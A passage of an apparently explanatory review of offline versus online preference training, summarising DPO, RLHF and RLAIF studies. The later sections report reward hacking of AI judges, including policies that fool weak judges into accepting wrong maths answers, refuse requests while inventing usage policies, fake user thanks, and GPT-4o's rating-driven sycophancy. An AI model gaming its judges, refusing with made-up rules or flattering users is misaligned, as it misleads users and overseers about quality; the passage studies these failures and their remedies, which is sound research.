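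Kim and colleagues used fixed reward models. On TL;DR, they trained a small Pythia policy for five rounds on its own new summaries, and an offline copy for five passes over the first round's summaries. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets. The online policy kept improving, while the offline one levelled off early and then got worse. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat, offline DPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 41.3% after three passes. Online DPO scored 39.8% after its first round, then pulled ahead with 43.2% after its second and 45.4% after its third. In both tests the online policy also received more labelled pairs, so it is hard to attribute its advantage to coverage alone.

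The theory suggests a design that needs only two rounds and has a bound that doesn't depend on $C$. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and half comes from a fixed set of responses chosen in advance to vary as many features as possible. Kim and colleagues haven't tested this design on language models, and calculating the fixed set requires solving a separate problem for every prompt.

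### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues argue that many language tasks have a generation–verification gap, in which a simple function can recognise a good response but producing one takes a more complicated function. A sudoku solution is likewise much quicker to check than to find.

For summaries, a reward model sees the finished text and returns one number. A policy has to choose each word before the rest exists. Under the optimal policy for a reward $r$, with the entropy bonus, the value of continuing a response with a particular next token is

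$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{y' \,\text{beginning with}\, y_{\le t}} e^{r(x,y')}$$

and the token's probability is proportional to $e^{Q}$. To choose well after "Going on my first ever date", the policy must in effect account for every way the summary could end. DPO learns these values directly from the stored pairs. RLHF learns $r$ from the pairs and leaves the harder calculation to reinforcement learning, which consumes computation but no further human labels.

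This needs one more assumption, since reward models and policies usually share an architecture and could in principle represent equally complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues point to evidence that large neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If so, the reward model will probably learn a simple rule, and reinforcement learning will produce a policy that is optimal for it. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs but don't follow any simple rule for what makes a good summary.

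The researchers first checked whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They had policies write up to 25 summaries per post and used reward models of different sizes to choose the best. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement, whereas larger policies wrote better summaries. These results fit the hypothesis, but they show only that the small reward models were large enough for this task.

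Two further experiments changed the task so that judging would be no easier than writing. The first asked for two-word summaries, which left the policy almost nothing to plan, and used GPT-4o to write and rank the training pairs. The second replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's words and their order match a reference summary withheld from the models. A reward model would need that reference to predict the score perfectly, and a policy that had the reference could copy it.

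For each task, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with offline DPO, then gave it a round of online DPO with a reward model fitted to the same pairs:

| Task | Measure | Offline DPO | After an online round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full summaries, human labels | GPT-4o win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Full summaries, GPT-4o labels | GPT-4o win rate | 56.8% | 65.2% |
| Two-word summaries | GPT-4o win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
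| Full summaries, ROUGE-L labels | ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The online round added 8 to 10 points on the ordinary tasks and almost nothing on the altered ones. The hypothesis predicted this, which counts in its favour, but other explanations predict it too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a stored dataset covers them better and fresh samples have less to add. With ROUGE-L, the reward model can't learn the part of the score that depends on the hidden reference. Online training gains little from an uninformative reward model, however hard judging is compared with writing.

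Swamy and colleagues also tested several rival hypotheses. One was that extra samples make optimisation easier even if they add no information, just as extra numbers make a sudoku quicker to solve. If so, more prompts should help further. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% with the smaller policy and from 60.8% to 61.2% with the larger one.

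Many different policies wrote the stored TL;DR pairs, so another possible explanation was that reward models benefit more than policies do from varied data. To test this, the researchers replaced those pairs with summaries from the SFT baseline alone, labelled by GPT-4o. The gap remained, as the second row of the table shows.

Another result from that run fits their account less well. When online DPO started from the SFT baseline, with a reward model labelling more of the baseline's own summaries, it reached 58.8%, only 2 points above offline DPO. It reached 65.2% when the offline DPO policy wrote the new summaries and the same reward model labelled them. Some of the extra gain may come from longer training, but in the run with human labels a second offline pass added just 2.5 points, compared with 9.6 for the online round. The gain therefore seems to depend on which policy writes the new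 pairs, as Kim and colleagues' theory would suggest.

Swamy and colleagues did not rule out the hypothesis that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar responses. In their tests, a separate reward model gave held-out human choices a higher likelihood than DPO's implicit reward did, 0.593 against 0.526 with the smaller model and 0.610 against 0.545 with the larger. It was also better at picking the best of many new summaries. Removing the reference model from DPO's reward closed more than half of the difference in likelihood. They think this better generalisation itself needs explaining, and that the simplicity of judging could be the cause.

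### Explicit and implicit reward models

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that iterative DPO does better largely because it uses an explicit reward model to label new responses. Unlike DPO's implicit reward, an explicit reward model has a separate output for the score.

A simulation used single-turn helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with 4,700 training prompts. A golden reward model based on Mistral 7B labelled the stored pairs and scored the final policies. The policy and the explicit reward model started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each using a different third of the prompts. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt, and the explicit reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair.

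The researchers also wanted to know how much an explicit model could help without new responses. Their method, DP3O, trains an explicit model on the stored pairs, then uses its probabilities to soften the labels on those same pairs. If $\hat p$ is the explicit model's probability that the labelled winner is better, the policy's target is

$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\hat p = 0.7$, the target is 76%, and the update stops at that point, as it does with Calandriello and colleagues' weighted labels. If the explicit model strongly disagrees with a label, say $\hat p = 0.2$, the target falls to 36% and training favours the labelled loser. The model can therefore overrule labels that look like mistakes.

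| Method | Win rate over SFT baseline | Win rate over preferred stored responses | Average | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.62% | 47.90% | 63.26% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 82.65% | 53.24% | 67.95% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.01% | 45.66% | 61.84% | Not given |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.30% | 61.09% | 72.69% | 2.67 hours |

Iterative DPO finished 9.4 points ahead of offline DPO on average, although it was slightly behind after two rounds. DP3O closed about half of that gap (4.7 points) with no new responses and 42% less training time than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to iterative DPO's. That is reasonable for the win rate over the SFT baseline but generous for the comparison with preferred stored responses, where DP3O closed only 5.3 points of a 13.2-point gap.

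The type of reward model mattered more than softening the labels. Two methods that smooth every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO, averaging 54.67% and 58.30%. DP3O also did worse when an implicit reward model supplied the soft labels. A method that trained the policy to match the explicit model's scores instead of its probabilities averaged 64.59%.

DP3O also improved on DPO with larger models trained on human-style chat data, though by less. With Mistral 7B, its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 17.6%, against 15.1% for DPO. With Llama 3 8B, it was 19.3%, against 18.2%. But soft labels do not always help. In Kim and colleagues' offline chat runs, a method using a reward model's soft labels reached 36.5%, while DPO with hard labels from the same reward model reached 41.3%.

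Why should an explicit model learn better when the underlying network is the same? Zhang and colleagues give a standard result from learning theory. For a finite set of $|\mathcal{F}|$ candidate preference functions that includes the true one, the average error after $n$ pairs is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than

$$\frac{2 \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}$$

A more flexible model can represent more candidate reward functions, so it needs more preference pairs for the same guarantee. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the explicit score comes from a final layer with about 2,000 parameters. The implicit reward uses the token-prediction layer, which has about 103 million parameters, and sums a log-ratio for each token in the response.

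To see whether this flexibility mattered in practice, they trained both kinds of model on pairs with random labels. After three epochs, DPO's training loss was close to zero, so it had memorised the random labels, and its loss on correctly labelled validation pairs had risen. The explicit model's loss stayed near the level of guessing on both sets. The two models learned very different things from the same short training run, but this doesn't prove that the explicit model could never memorise the labels, since most of its 1.4 billion parameters were also trainable.

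Zhang and colleagues assume that the policy can express more functions than the reward model, and so has more ways to be wrong. Swamy and colleagues instead assume that both models can express the same functions and that the true reward is simple. Under either assumption, the explicit reward model should need less data.

An explicit reward model can still help when it assumes the wrong form for preferences. In another test, the true preferences came from a language model prompted to compare responses, and these need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. An explicit Bradley–Terry reward model matched 82.4% of those preferences, while a prompted 2-billion-parameter Gemma matched 52.2% and a version trained for the task matched 68.3%. DP3O policies trained with the reward model, the prompted Gemma and the trained Gemma beat the reference model 77.1%, 70.4% and 74.8% of the time, respectively.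 The 70.4% is odd, since the prompted Gemma's choices were barely better than guesses.

### When the labels are noisy

If the benefit comes through a learned reward model, it should disappear when that model is bad. Zhang and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels at random and repeated the main experiment. The table gives the average win rates:

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
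|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.26% | 67.95% | 72.69% |
| 30% | 49.13% | 59.60% | 54.40% |
| 45% | 37.62% | 39.89% | 11.33% |

With 30% noise, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO but fell behind DP3O. With 45% noise it collapsed.

The noise was severe. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, flipping 30% of labels reduces its apparent win rate to 62%, and flipping 45% reduces it to 53%. With 45% flipped, the win rate is 3 points above 50% instead of 30, so detecting the preference takes about 100 times as many labels. The explicit model still had to learn from the same 4,700 prompts.

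Offline DPO's 37.62% is unimpressive because its policy beat the SFT baseline in only 52.10% of comparisons, so training had barely changed quality. Iterative DPO made the policy much worse, and it beat the baseline in only 16.76% of comparisons. Random reward scores would not have pushed the policy in a consistent direction, so the reward model probably favoured bad responses consistently. Iterative DPO would have magnified that bias by training on the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses, where the reward model's errors tend to be largest. Most of the decline came in the first round, after which the policy beat the baseline in only 24.42% of comparisons.

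Real datasets are rarely this noisy, but developers can easily guard against the problem by testing the reward model on held-out pairs with reliable labels before using it to label new responses. If it does little better than chance, online training is likely to do more harm than offline training would.

### Telling the explanations apart

Zhang and colleagues' most informative test is an ablation of iterative DPO. They kept the three rounds of new responses but labelled them with the policy's implicit reward instead of the explicit model. The average win rate fell from 72.69% to 66.76%. Using the explicit model's soft labels in each round raised it to 74.25%. Together with the offline results, this comes close to varying the samples and the reward model separately:

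| Pairs | Without an explicit reward model | With an explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 63.26% | 67.95% with soft labels |
| New in each round | 66.76% | 72.69% with hard labels, 74.25% with soft labels |

New pairs added 3.5 points without an explicit model and 6.3 points with one (comparing the two soft-label runs). The explicit model added 4.7 points on stored pairs and between 5.9 and 7.5 on new ones. These results suggest that new pairs and an explicit model help by similar amounts, and that each helps slightly more when combined with the other.

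The comparison in the table isn't clean. The golden model labelled the stored pairs, so their labels were better than any a learned model could provide. Each new pair was the best and worst of eight responses, whereas each stored pair came from only two, and that wider contrast may account for some of the gain. The results also come from only one small model in a simulation.

Even so, it is hard to explain by any single cause. If an explicit reward model were all that mattered, DP3O should have matched iterative DPO. Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data test also counts against that explanation, because their proxy had labelled every pair and the policy still mostly failed to learn from the pairs out of order. If coverage were all that mattered, the choice of reward model should have made little difference to the iterative runs.

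Despite their differences, the explanations all trace offline training's weakness to responses that the stored pairs provide little information about. They also all require reasonable judgements of those responses, whether from bounded scores, an exact oracle or an accurate reward model. The explanations fit together as a sequence. An explicit model learns a fairly simple preference from the pairs, its scores move the policy towards better responses, and new samples let the trainer apply those scores to the responses the policy now produces.

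If poor coverage is the main problem, better-chosen stored pairs should close the gap. If the main problem is the implicit reward, a better way of using an explicit reward model offline should be enough. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the gap depends on the task and should be larger when responses are long and complicated.

A full version of the experiment would start from one set of human comparisons. The SFT baseline would generate one set of new pairs and the current policy another, with the same number of candidates per prompt. An explicit reward model and the policy's implicit reward would each label both sets, and every run would use the same reference model and number of updates. A gain that depended on which model generated the pairs would point to coverage as the cause, and one that depended on how the pairs were labelled would point to the explicit reward model.

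Separating the effect of coverage from the ease of judging would require a different task, with very short responses, where the SFT baseline hardly ever writes the best one. This task would need almost no planning, so if Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis is right, online training should add little. If coverage is the explanation, online training should help a lot, because the stored pairs would almost never include the response the policy needs to learn.

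## How does live feedback differ from a fixed reward model?

A fixed reward model scores new responses using preferences collected earlier, whereas a live judge, human or AI, assesses the new responses directly. Live feedback helps most when the judge is better than the reward model it replaces. A policy can learn to exploit flaws in either the judge or the reward model.

### How a reward model goes stale

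A stale reward model can reward faults it never learned to recognise. For example, if readers preferred detailed summaries and hardly any of the stored summaries contained invented details, the model may reward invented details too.

Anthropic's researchers looked for this effect in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by splitting their stored comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and used the other only to monitor it. The two models gave similar average scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the monitor. This test probably understates the problem, because two models trained on the same kind of data can share blind spots.

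Better responses are also harder to compare. The researchers later trained a reward model on responses from three sources. It predicted people's choices 74% of the time for responses from their early models, 70% for the same kind of model with an earlier reward model picking the best of several samples, and 67% for policies from later rounds of RLHF. The training data included all three sources, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the decline. Good responses probably differ less from one another, which makes people's choices less predictable, and new labels don't remove that difficulty.

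### Retraining on new human labels

Ziegler and colleagues kept the reward model current by collecting labels while the policy trained. They fitted it at the start and retrained it 19 times, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. They also trained another policy with a fixed reward model. Both reward models were trained on 60,000 labels, but the fixed one learned only from the original model's summaries.

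The 71% win rate for the retrained reward model on TL;DR comes from the paper's introduction, but its results table gives 64%. The win rate on news articles was 65%. These leads are uncertain because each policy came from a single training run, and the runs varied a good deal. The policy trained with 60,000 fresh labels beat a similar one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Extra labels are unlikely to have made the policy worse, so chance differences between runs may be nearly as large as the apparent benefit of retraining.

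On TL;DR, the winning policy copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 96% of the time. Copying the first three sentences of the post did slightly better, beating the policy in 55% of comparisons.

Copying has an advantage because copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model, 26 of the policy's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model fine-tuned on the users' summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers also used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, since copying is much easier to check than accuracy. When choosing one of four summaries, the labellers agreed with the researchers 38% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time.

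Retraining could not correct this, because it only made the reward model better at predicting what these labellers would choose. Collecting labels live made the problem harder to catch in time, because by the time the quality checks identified a poor labeller, some of their labels might already have trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in large batches between training runs, as Stiennon and colleagues later did.

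"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a run in which a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy still wrote fluent English but was optimised for the lowest possible ratings. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, it soon produced only such text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. The paper suggests letting any labeller stop a run. Live human feedback makes this safeguard possible but does not provide it automatically.

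In Anthropic's version, researchers trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and added those comparisons to the existing data. Roughly once a week, they trained new reward models and policies on all the data. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they had crowdworkers evaluate several versions of the policy at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to one trained only on the early data, but the newer models also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test of two 52-billion-parameter policies, each trained with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons. The first used only the early data, while the second drew equally from the three sources. Crowdworkers still preferred the second policy. Since the number of labels was the same, the gain came from which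 responses people had compared. The test covered only helpfulness, and some of the benefit may have come from the best-of-several responses, which don't require a new policy.

### Asking an AI judge directly

Direct-RLAIF uses an AI model's ratings directly, so it has no separate reward model that can become outdated as the policy changes. Each rating is an average of the scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the AI model gives each score. If the model gives 7 a 60% probability and 8 a 40% probability, the rating is 7.4, which the trainer rescales to between −1 and 1.

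Lee and colleagues compared direct-RLAIF with ordinary RLAIF on summarisation, using PaLM 2 XS as the AI labeller in both. In ordinary RLAIF, the labeller's choices trained a reward model of the same size. People preferred direct-RLAIF's summaries to ordinary RLAIF's 60% of the time. Against the SFT baseline, direct-RLAIF won 74% of comparisons and ordinary RLAIF won 68%.

The live judge did better even though it was no larger than the reward model and had supplied its training labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have gone stale as the policy's summaries changed, or may have lost information from the start because it learned the labeller's preferences second-hand. Retraining the reward model on labels for the policy's latest summaries would help to separate these explanations, because that would fix the staleness but the model would still be learning second-hand.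 Some of the difference could also come from the live judge rating summaries one at a time, whereas the reward model learned from comparisons.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar test with online DPO, replacing the live annotator with the reward model from their RLAIF run and changing nothing else. The resulting policy beat RLAIF, but it won fewer than 30% of comparisons judged by Gemini Pro against online DPO with the live annotator. They conclude that the reward model did not generalise to the policy's new responses.

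Model size is an equally plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues do not state how large their reward model was, but they followed Lee and colleagues' training procedure, in which every reward model was PaLM 2 XS. The live annotator was PaLM 2 L, so the test probably compared a small fixed reward model with a far larger live annotator.

Another of their results suggests that the quality of the judge matters more than whether it is live. When the live annotator was PaLM 2 XS, online DPO won only 41% of comparisons with RLAIF. RLAIF used a fixed reward model that was probably the same size as PaLM 2 XS but had been trained on the choices of the stronger PaLM 2 L. RLAIF's advantage is unlikely to come from its algorithm, because online DPO beat it when both used the same reward model.

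A fairer test would use PaLM 2 L as the live annotator and train a reward model of the same size on its labels. Until someone runs that test, Lee and colleagues' 60% figure is the better evidence of what a live AI judge adds, though it comes from one task and one small model.

### Steering by prompt

A prompted judge is much easier to redirect than a reward model. If a developer decides that responses should be shorter, a reward model needs new labels and more training, while an AI annotator needs a different instruction. Guo and colleagues tested this by training three policies for helpfulness with different instructions to the annotator:

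| Which response the annotator should prefer | Average length | Human rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The more helpful one | About 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| The more helpful one, or the shorter if quality is similar | About 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| The more helpful and shorter one | About 40 tokens | 3.26 |

The SFT baseline scored 3.19, so the strictest instruction removed nearly all of the gain from training. Steering may still have worked as intended, because the annotator had been told to value brevity for its own sake, while the human ratings measured quality. But a small change in wording had a large effect, and the developer would have learned of the drop in quality only by asking people to rate the responses.

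Guo and colleagues also used the prompt to fix a fault. In early experiments, the policy learned to write the user's next message, such as "That's very helpful, thank you!" The annotator presumably counted the thanks as a sign of a helpful answer. They stopped the behaviour by adding a line to the prompt that told the annotator to treat such responses as unhelpful. The change was small, but someone first had to read the responses and notice the problem.

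### Exploiting a live judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the developer wants, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Noise largely averages out over many responses, but a consistent bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. Live judging keeps the scores coming for new responses without making $B$ any smaller.

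Grade-school mathematics makes the problem easy to measure because each answer is either right or wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO. A frozen AI judge read each new solution without seeing the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right became the reward. The table shows what happened to a 0.5-billion-parameter policy over 150 updates, measured on problems held out from training:

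| Source of reward | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Known correct answers | 33% → 32% | Not applicable |

The smallest judge ended up accepting every answer the policy gave, though fewer than one in ten were correct. The largest judge was fooled much less, but it also came to accept more answers without any gain in accuracy. It accepted one solution, from a larger policy, that was right at every step until it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less.

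The policy in the last row barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers, so its poor results may not be entirely due to the judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy is a better test, because rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, while none of the judges produced a detectable gain. Wang used no KL penalty, which would normally have restrained the policy somewhat.

### When the model judges itself

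A policy can also act as its own judge, so the judge is always as recent as the responses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 4B answer mathematics problems, accept or reject its own answers, and train on the resulting pairs with DPO. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The acceptance rate combines two quantities, the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong ones. In one run, the model began with 21% of answers correct and accepted 96% of those, along with 65% of the wrong ones:

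$$0.21 \times 0.96 + 0.79 \times 0.65 \approx 0.72$$

Training left the other figures almost unchanged but made the mistakes more convincing, raising the share of wrong answers accepted to 91%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, also accepted more wrong answers after training (55%, up from 44%). As a control, Zhou ran the same procedure with correctness as the reward, which raised accuracy by 3 points and did not inflate the acceptance rate.

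Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and a more capable policy gives the judge fewer wrong answers to accept. When the model could reason first, it got 76–88% of problems right before training, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

A model can improve by judging its own outputs. In Lee and colleagues' test on helpful dialogue, the starting policy and the live judge were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time. *RLSR* (2025) reports that models judging their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles and integration problems achieved results close to those from formal checking. But early gains may not last. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a self-judging model first became more accurate, then collapsed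 late in training while its reward kept rising. Giving the judge the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

### Judges that reason first

If judges are fooled because they decide too quickly, letting them reason before giving a score might help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions with no single correct answer. In place of people, they used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, to label the training data for smaller Qwen3 judges and to evaluate the finished policies. The Qwen3 judges scored the policies' new responses.

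Training with judges that gave a score immediately led to familiar over-optimisation, in which the judges' scores rose while the large model's fell. Training with judges that reasoned first produced policies that the large model rated very highly. Both kinds of judge had agreed with the large model about equally well in an ordinary accuracy test, so a developer could not have predicted the difference from that test.

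The high ratings were undeserved. The policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then state that the refusal was appropriate. The large model rated these responses highly even though its prompt included a rule against manipulative responses. So did GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0, so the benchmark alone would have suggested that the training was very successful.

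These failures don't overturn Guo and colleagues' results, because people also preferred the online policies. But a live judge needs checks that the policy cannot influence. Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before considering the policy's, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. This remedy suits problems with one right answer but not summaries, where two good responses can differ completely.

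*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward model with live judging for open-ended tasks. A language model periodically reads the policy's responses, looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes penalties for them. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and better results. This automates the kind of repair Guo and colleagues made by hand, but it still depends on a model detecting the flaw.

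### Live feedback from people

People could replace the AI annotator, but they work far more slowly. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 judgements to produce a visible change, which would take one user seven years at 100 pairs a day. They therefore consider the method impractical for adapting a model to one person.

Later work suggests that far fewer labels may be enough. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several schedules for collecting labels, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. In the offline version, they collected labels only on the SFT baseline's responses and trained the reward model on them before training the policy. In the periodic version, they collected labels on a newer policy's responses after every 25,600 choices and then retrained both models. In the online version, they updated both models after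 every 64 choices. The policy learned from its own fresh samples under every schedule, so the schedules differed mainly in how current the labels were.

Both the periodic and online versions did much better than the offline one with the same number of labels. Results were best when the algorithm also chose which responses to have labelled. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which response in each pair people would choose. The algorithm requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, comparing "positive" with "Neutral." would be informative, but comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would be useless. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000.

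Online training also tended to collapse eventually. The researchers' update multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by a signal, which is the response's predicted chance of winning minus one half. If one response has a 70% chance of winning, the two responses receive signals of +0.2 and −0.2. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse. A constant of 0.05, for example, would change these signals to +0.25 and −0.15. Lowering the learning rate or reverting to an earlier checkpoint gave worse results.

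Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but could not make it competitive. This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues' finding that a live annotator did better than a reward model. The results probably differ because of the supply of labels. An AI annotator can judge every new pair, so there is little need to predict its choices. When human labels are scarce, a reward model can use them to judge other responses. For every 64 labelled pairs, Asghari and colleagues' policy learned from up to 256 pairs. Their reward model also kept learning from new labels, so it was less likely to become outdated.

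The "human" choices in this study came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also judged the results. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently the methods learn that model's preferences. Real people are less consistent and may be harder to predict. The researchers measured the tenfold saving, but they only project that a million labels would match a billion offline. That projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they used.

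Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of labels further. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Haytham M. (2026) request a label only when an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and use the ensemble to label the rest. They report competitive results with fewer label requests than online DPO. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives theoretical guarantees for a different way of choosing responses to compare.

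Ratings from ordinary users are plentiful, but they have their own biases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it after positive results from tests with a small number of users. Those tests were poorly suited to detecting the problem, because users who give agreeable answers a thumbs-up will probably also prefer a model that gives more of them.

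## When does offline training match or beat online training?

Offline training roughly matched online training on Tang and colleagues' Chat Arena data, and it held up better than iterative DPO when nearly half the labels were wrong. It also matched or beat online training in more recent studies. In some of these, the stored responses were better than those the policy could generate, while others did not test the two methods on equal terms.

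### Llama 3 gained from its own responses, Zephyr from stored ones

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the model learned either from stored pairs of responses or from two of its own responses to each prompt. The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by several models. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair.

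The policy wrote its responses only once per round, and the training settings imply about 480 updates per round. This is iterative DPO, not fully online training. In the first round, both sets of pairs were fixed before training began. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates:

| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
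| Stored pairs | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored pairs | Stored pairs | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored pairs | Own responses | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own responses | Stored pairs | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own responses | Own responses | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama 3 improved three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on the stored pairs. Zephyr improved only 40% as much from its own responses as from the stored pairs, and Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own responses.

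Llama 3 had already been through RLHF, while the other two had only had supervised fine-tuning. Zephyr also initially wrote very short answers. Their average length rose from 824 to 1,903 after a round of training on stored pairs, but only to 1,278 after a round on its own responses. Zephyr probably learned from the stored pairs to write a kind of answer it rarely produced itself, which fits Kim and colleagues' argument about coverage.

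Zephyr did best when it trained on stored pairs first and its own responses second. The stored pairs gave it a better start, but a second round of training on them added only 3 points.

### Diverse data first, better data later

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing training into two stages. In "preference injection", the policy has learned little about the judge's preferences and needs diverse responses. In "preference fine-tuning", it needs high-quality ones.

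To test this, they had Llama 3 write a third set of pairs for Zephyr. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random response from this set to the stored winner 59% of the time, after adjusting for length, but the researchers measured the set as less diverse. The table shows how many points Zephyr gained from each set:

| Source of the pairs | Gain from the SFT baseline | Gain after a round on stored pairs |
|---|---|---|
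| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

Llama 3's responses helped less than the stored pairs at first and more later, as the two-stage account predicts. However, the researchers measured diversity by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, which captures contrast within pairs rather than variety across the dataset. Zephyr may therefore have benefited from clearer comparisons. The drop from 12.7 to 3.0 is unsurprising, because Zephyr was training on the same pairs a second time.

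Response quality doesn't fully explain the later stage either, and fresh samples from the policy seem to have had a separate benefit. Zephyr gained more from its own responses than from Llama 3's, although Zephyr was still the weaker model on AlpacaEval, at 20.8% against 24.6%.

To find the boundary between the stages, the researchers take two responses from the policy and two stored responses to the same prompt. PairRM compares each of the policy's responses with each stored one. If the stored responses win more often, the policy is in the first stage and should be trained on them. The test uses 2,000 prompts and takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of training.

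The policy's responses won 62% of these comparisons for Llama 3 and 23% for Phi-2. For Zephyr, the figure was 40% at the start and 66% after a round on stored pairs. (The formula in the paper gives the stored responses' share, but the results only make sense as the policy's share.)

The rule is a good predictor. With DPO, it picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases, covering five models with three starting points each. With SLiC, it did so in 8 of 9. But eight of those 22 correct choices were between options less than a point apart. In one serious error with SLiC, the rule recommended Llama 3's own responses after a round on stored pairs, and the model's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

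The rule's success only weakly supports the two stages, because the test measures which responses PairRM prefers rather than diversity. Llama 3's pairs were much worse than UltraFeedback for Zephyr's first round, though they should have been better if quality were enough.

### A small offline lead in Danish

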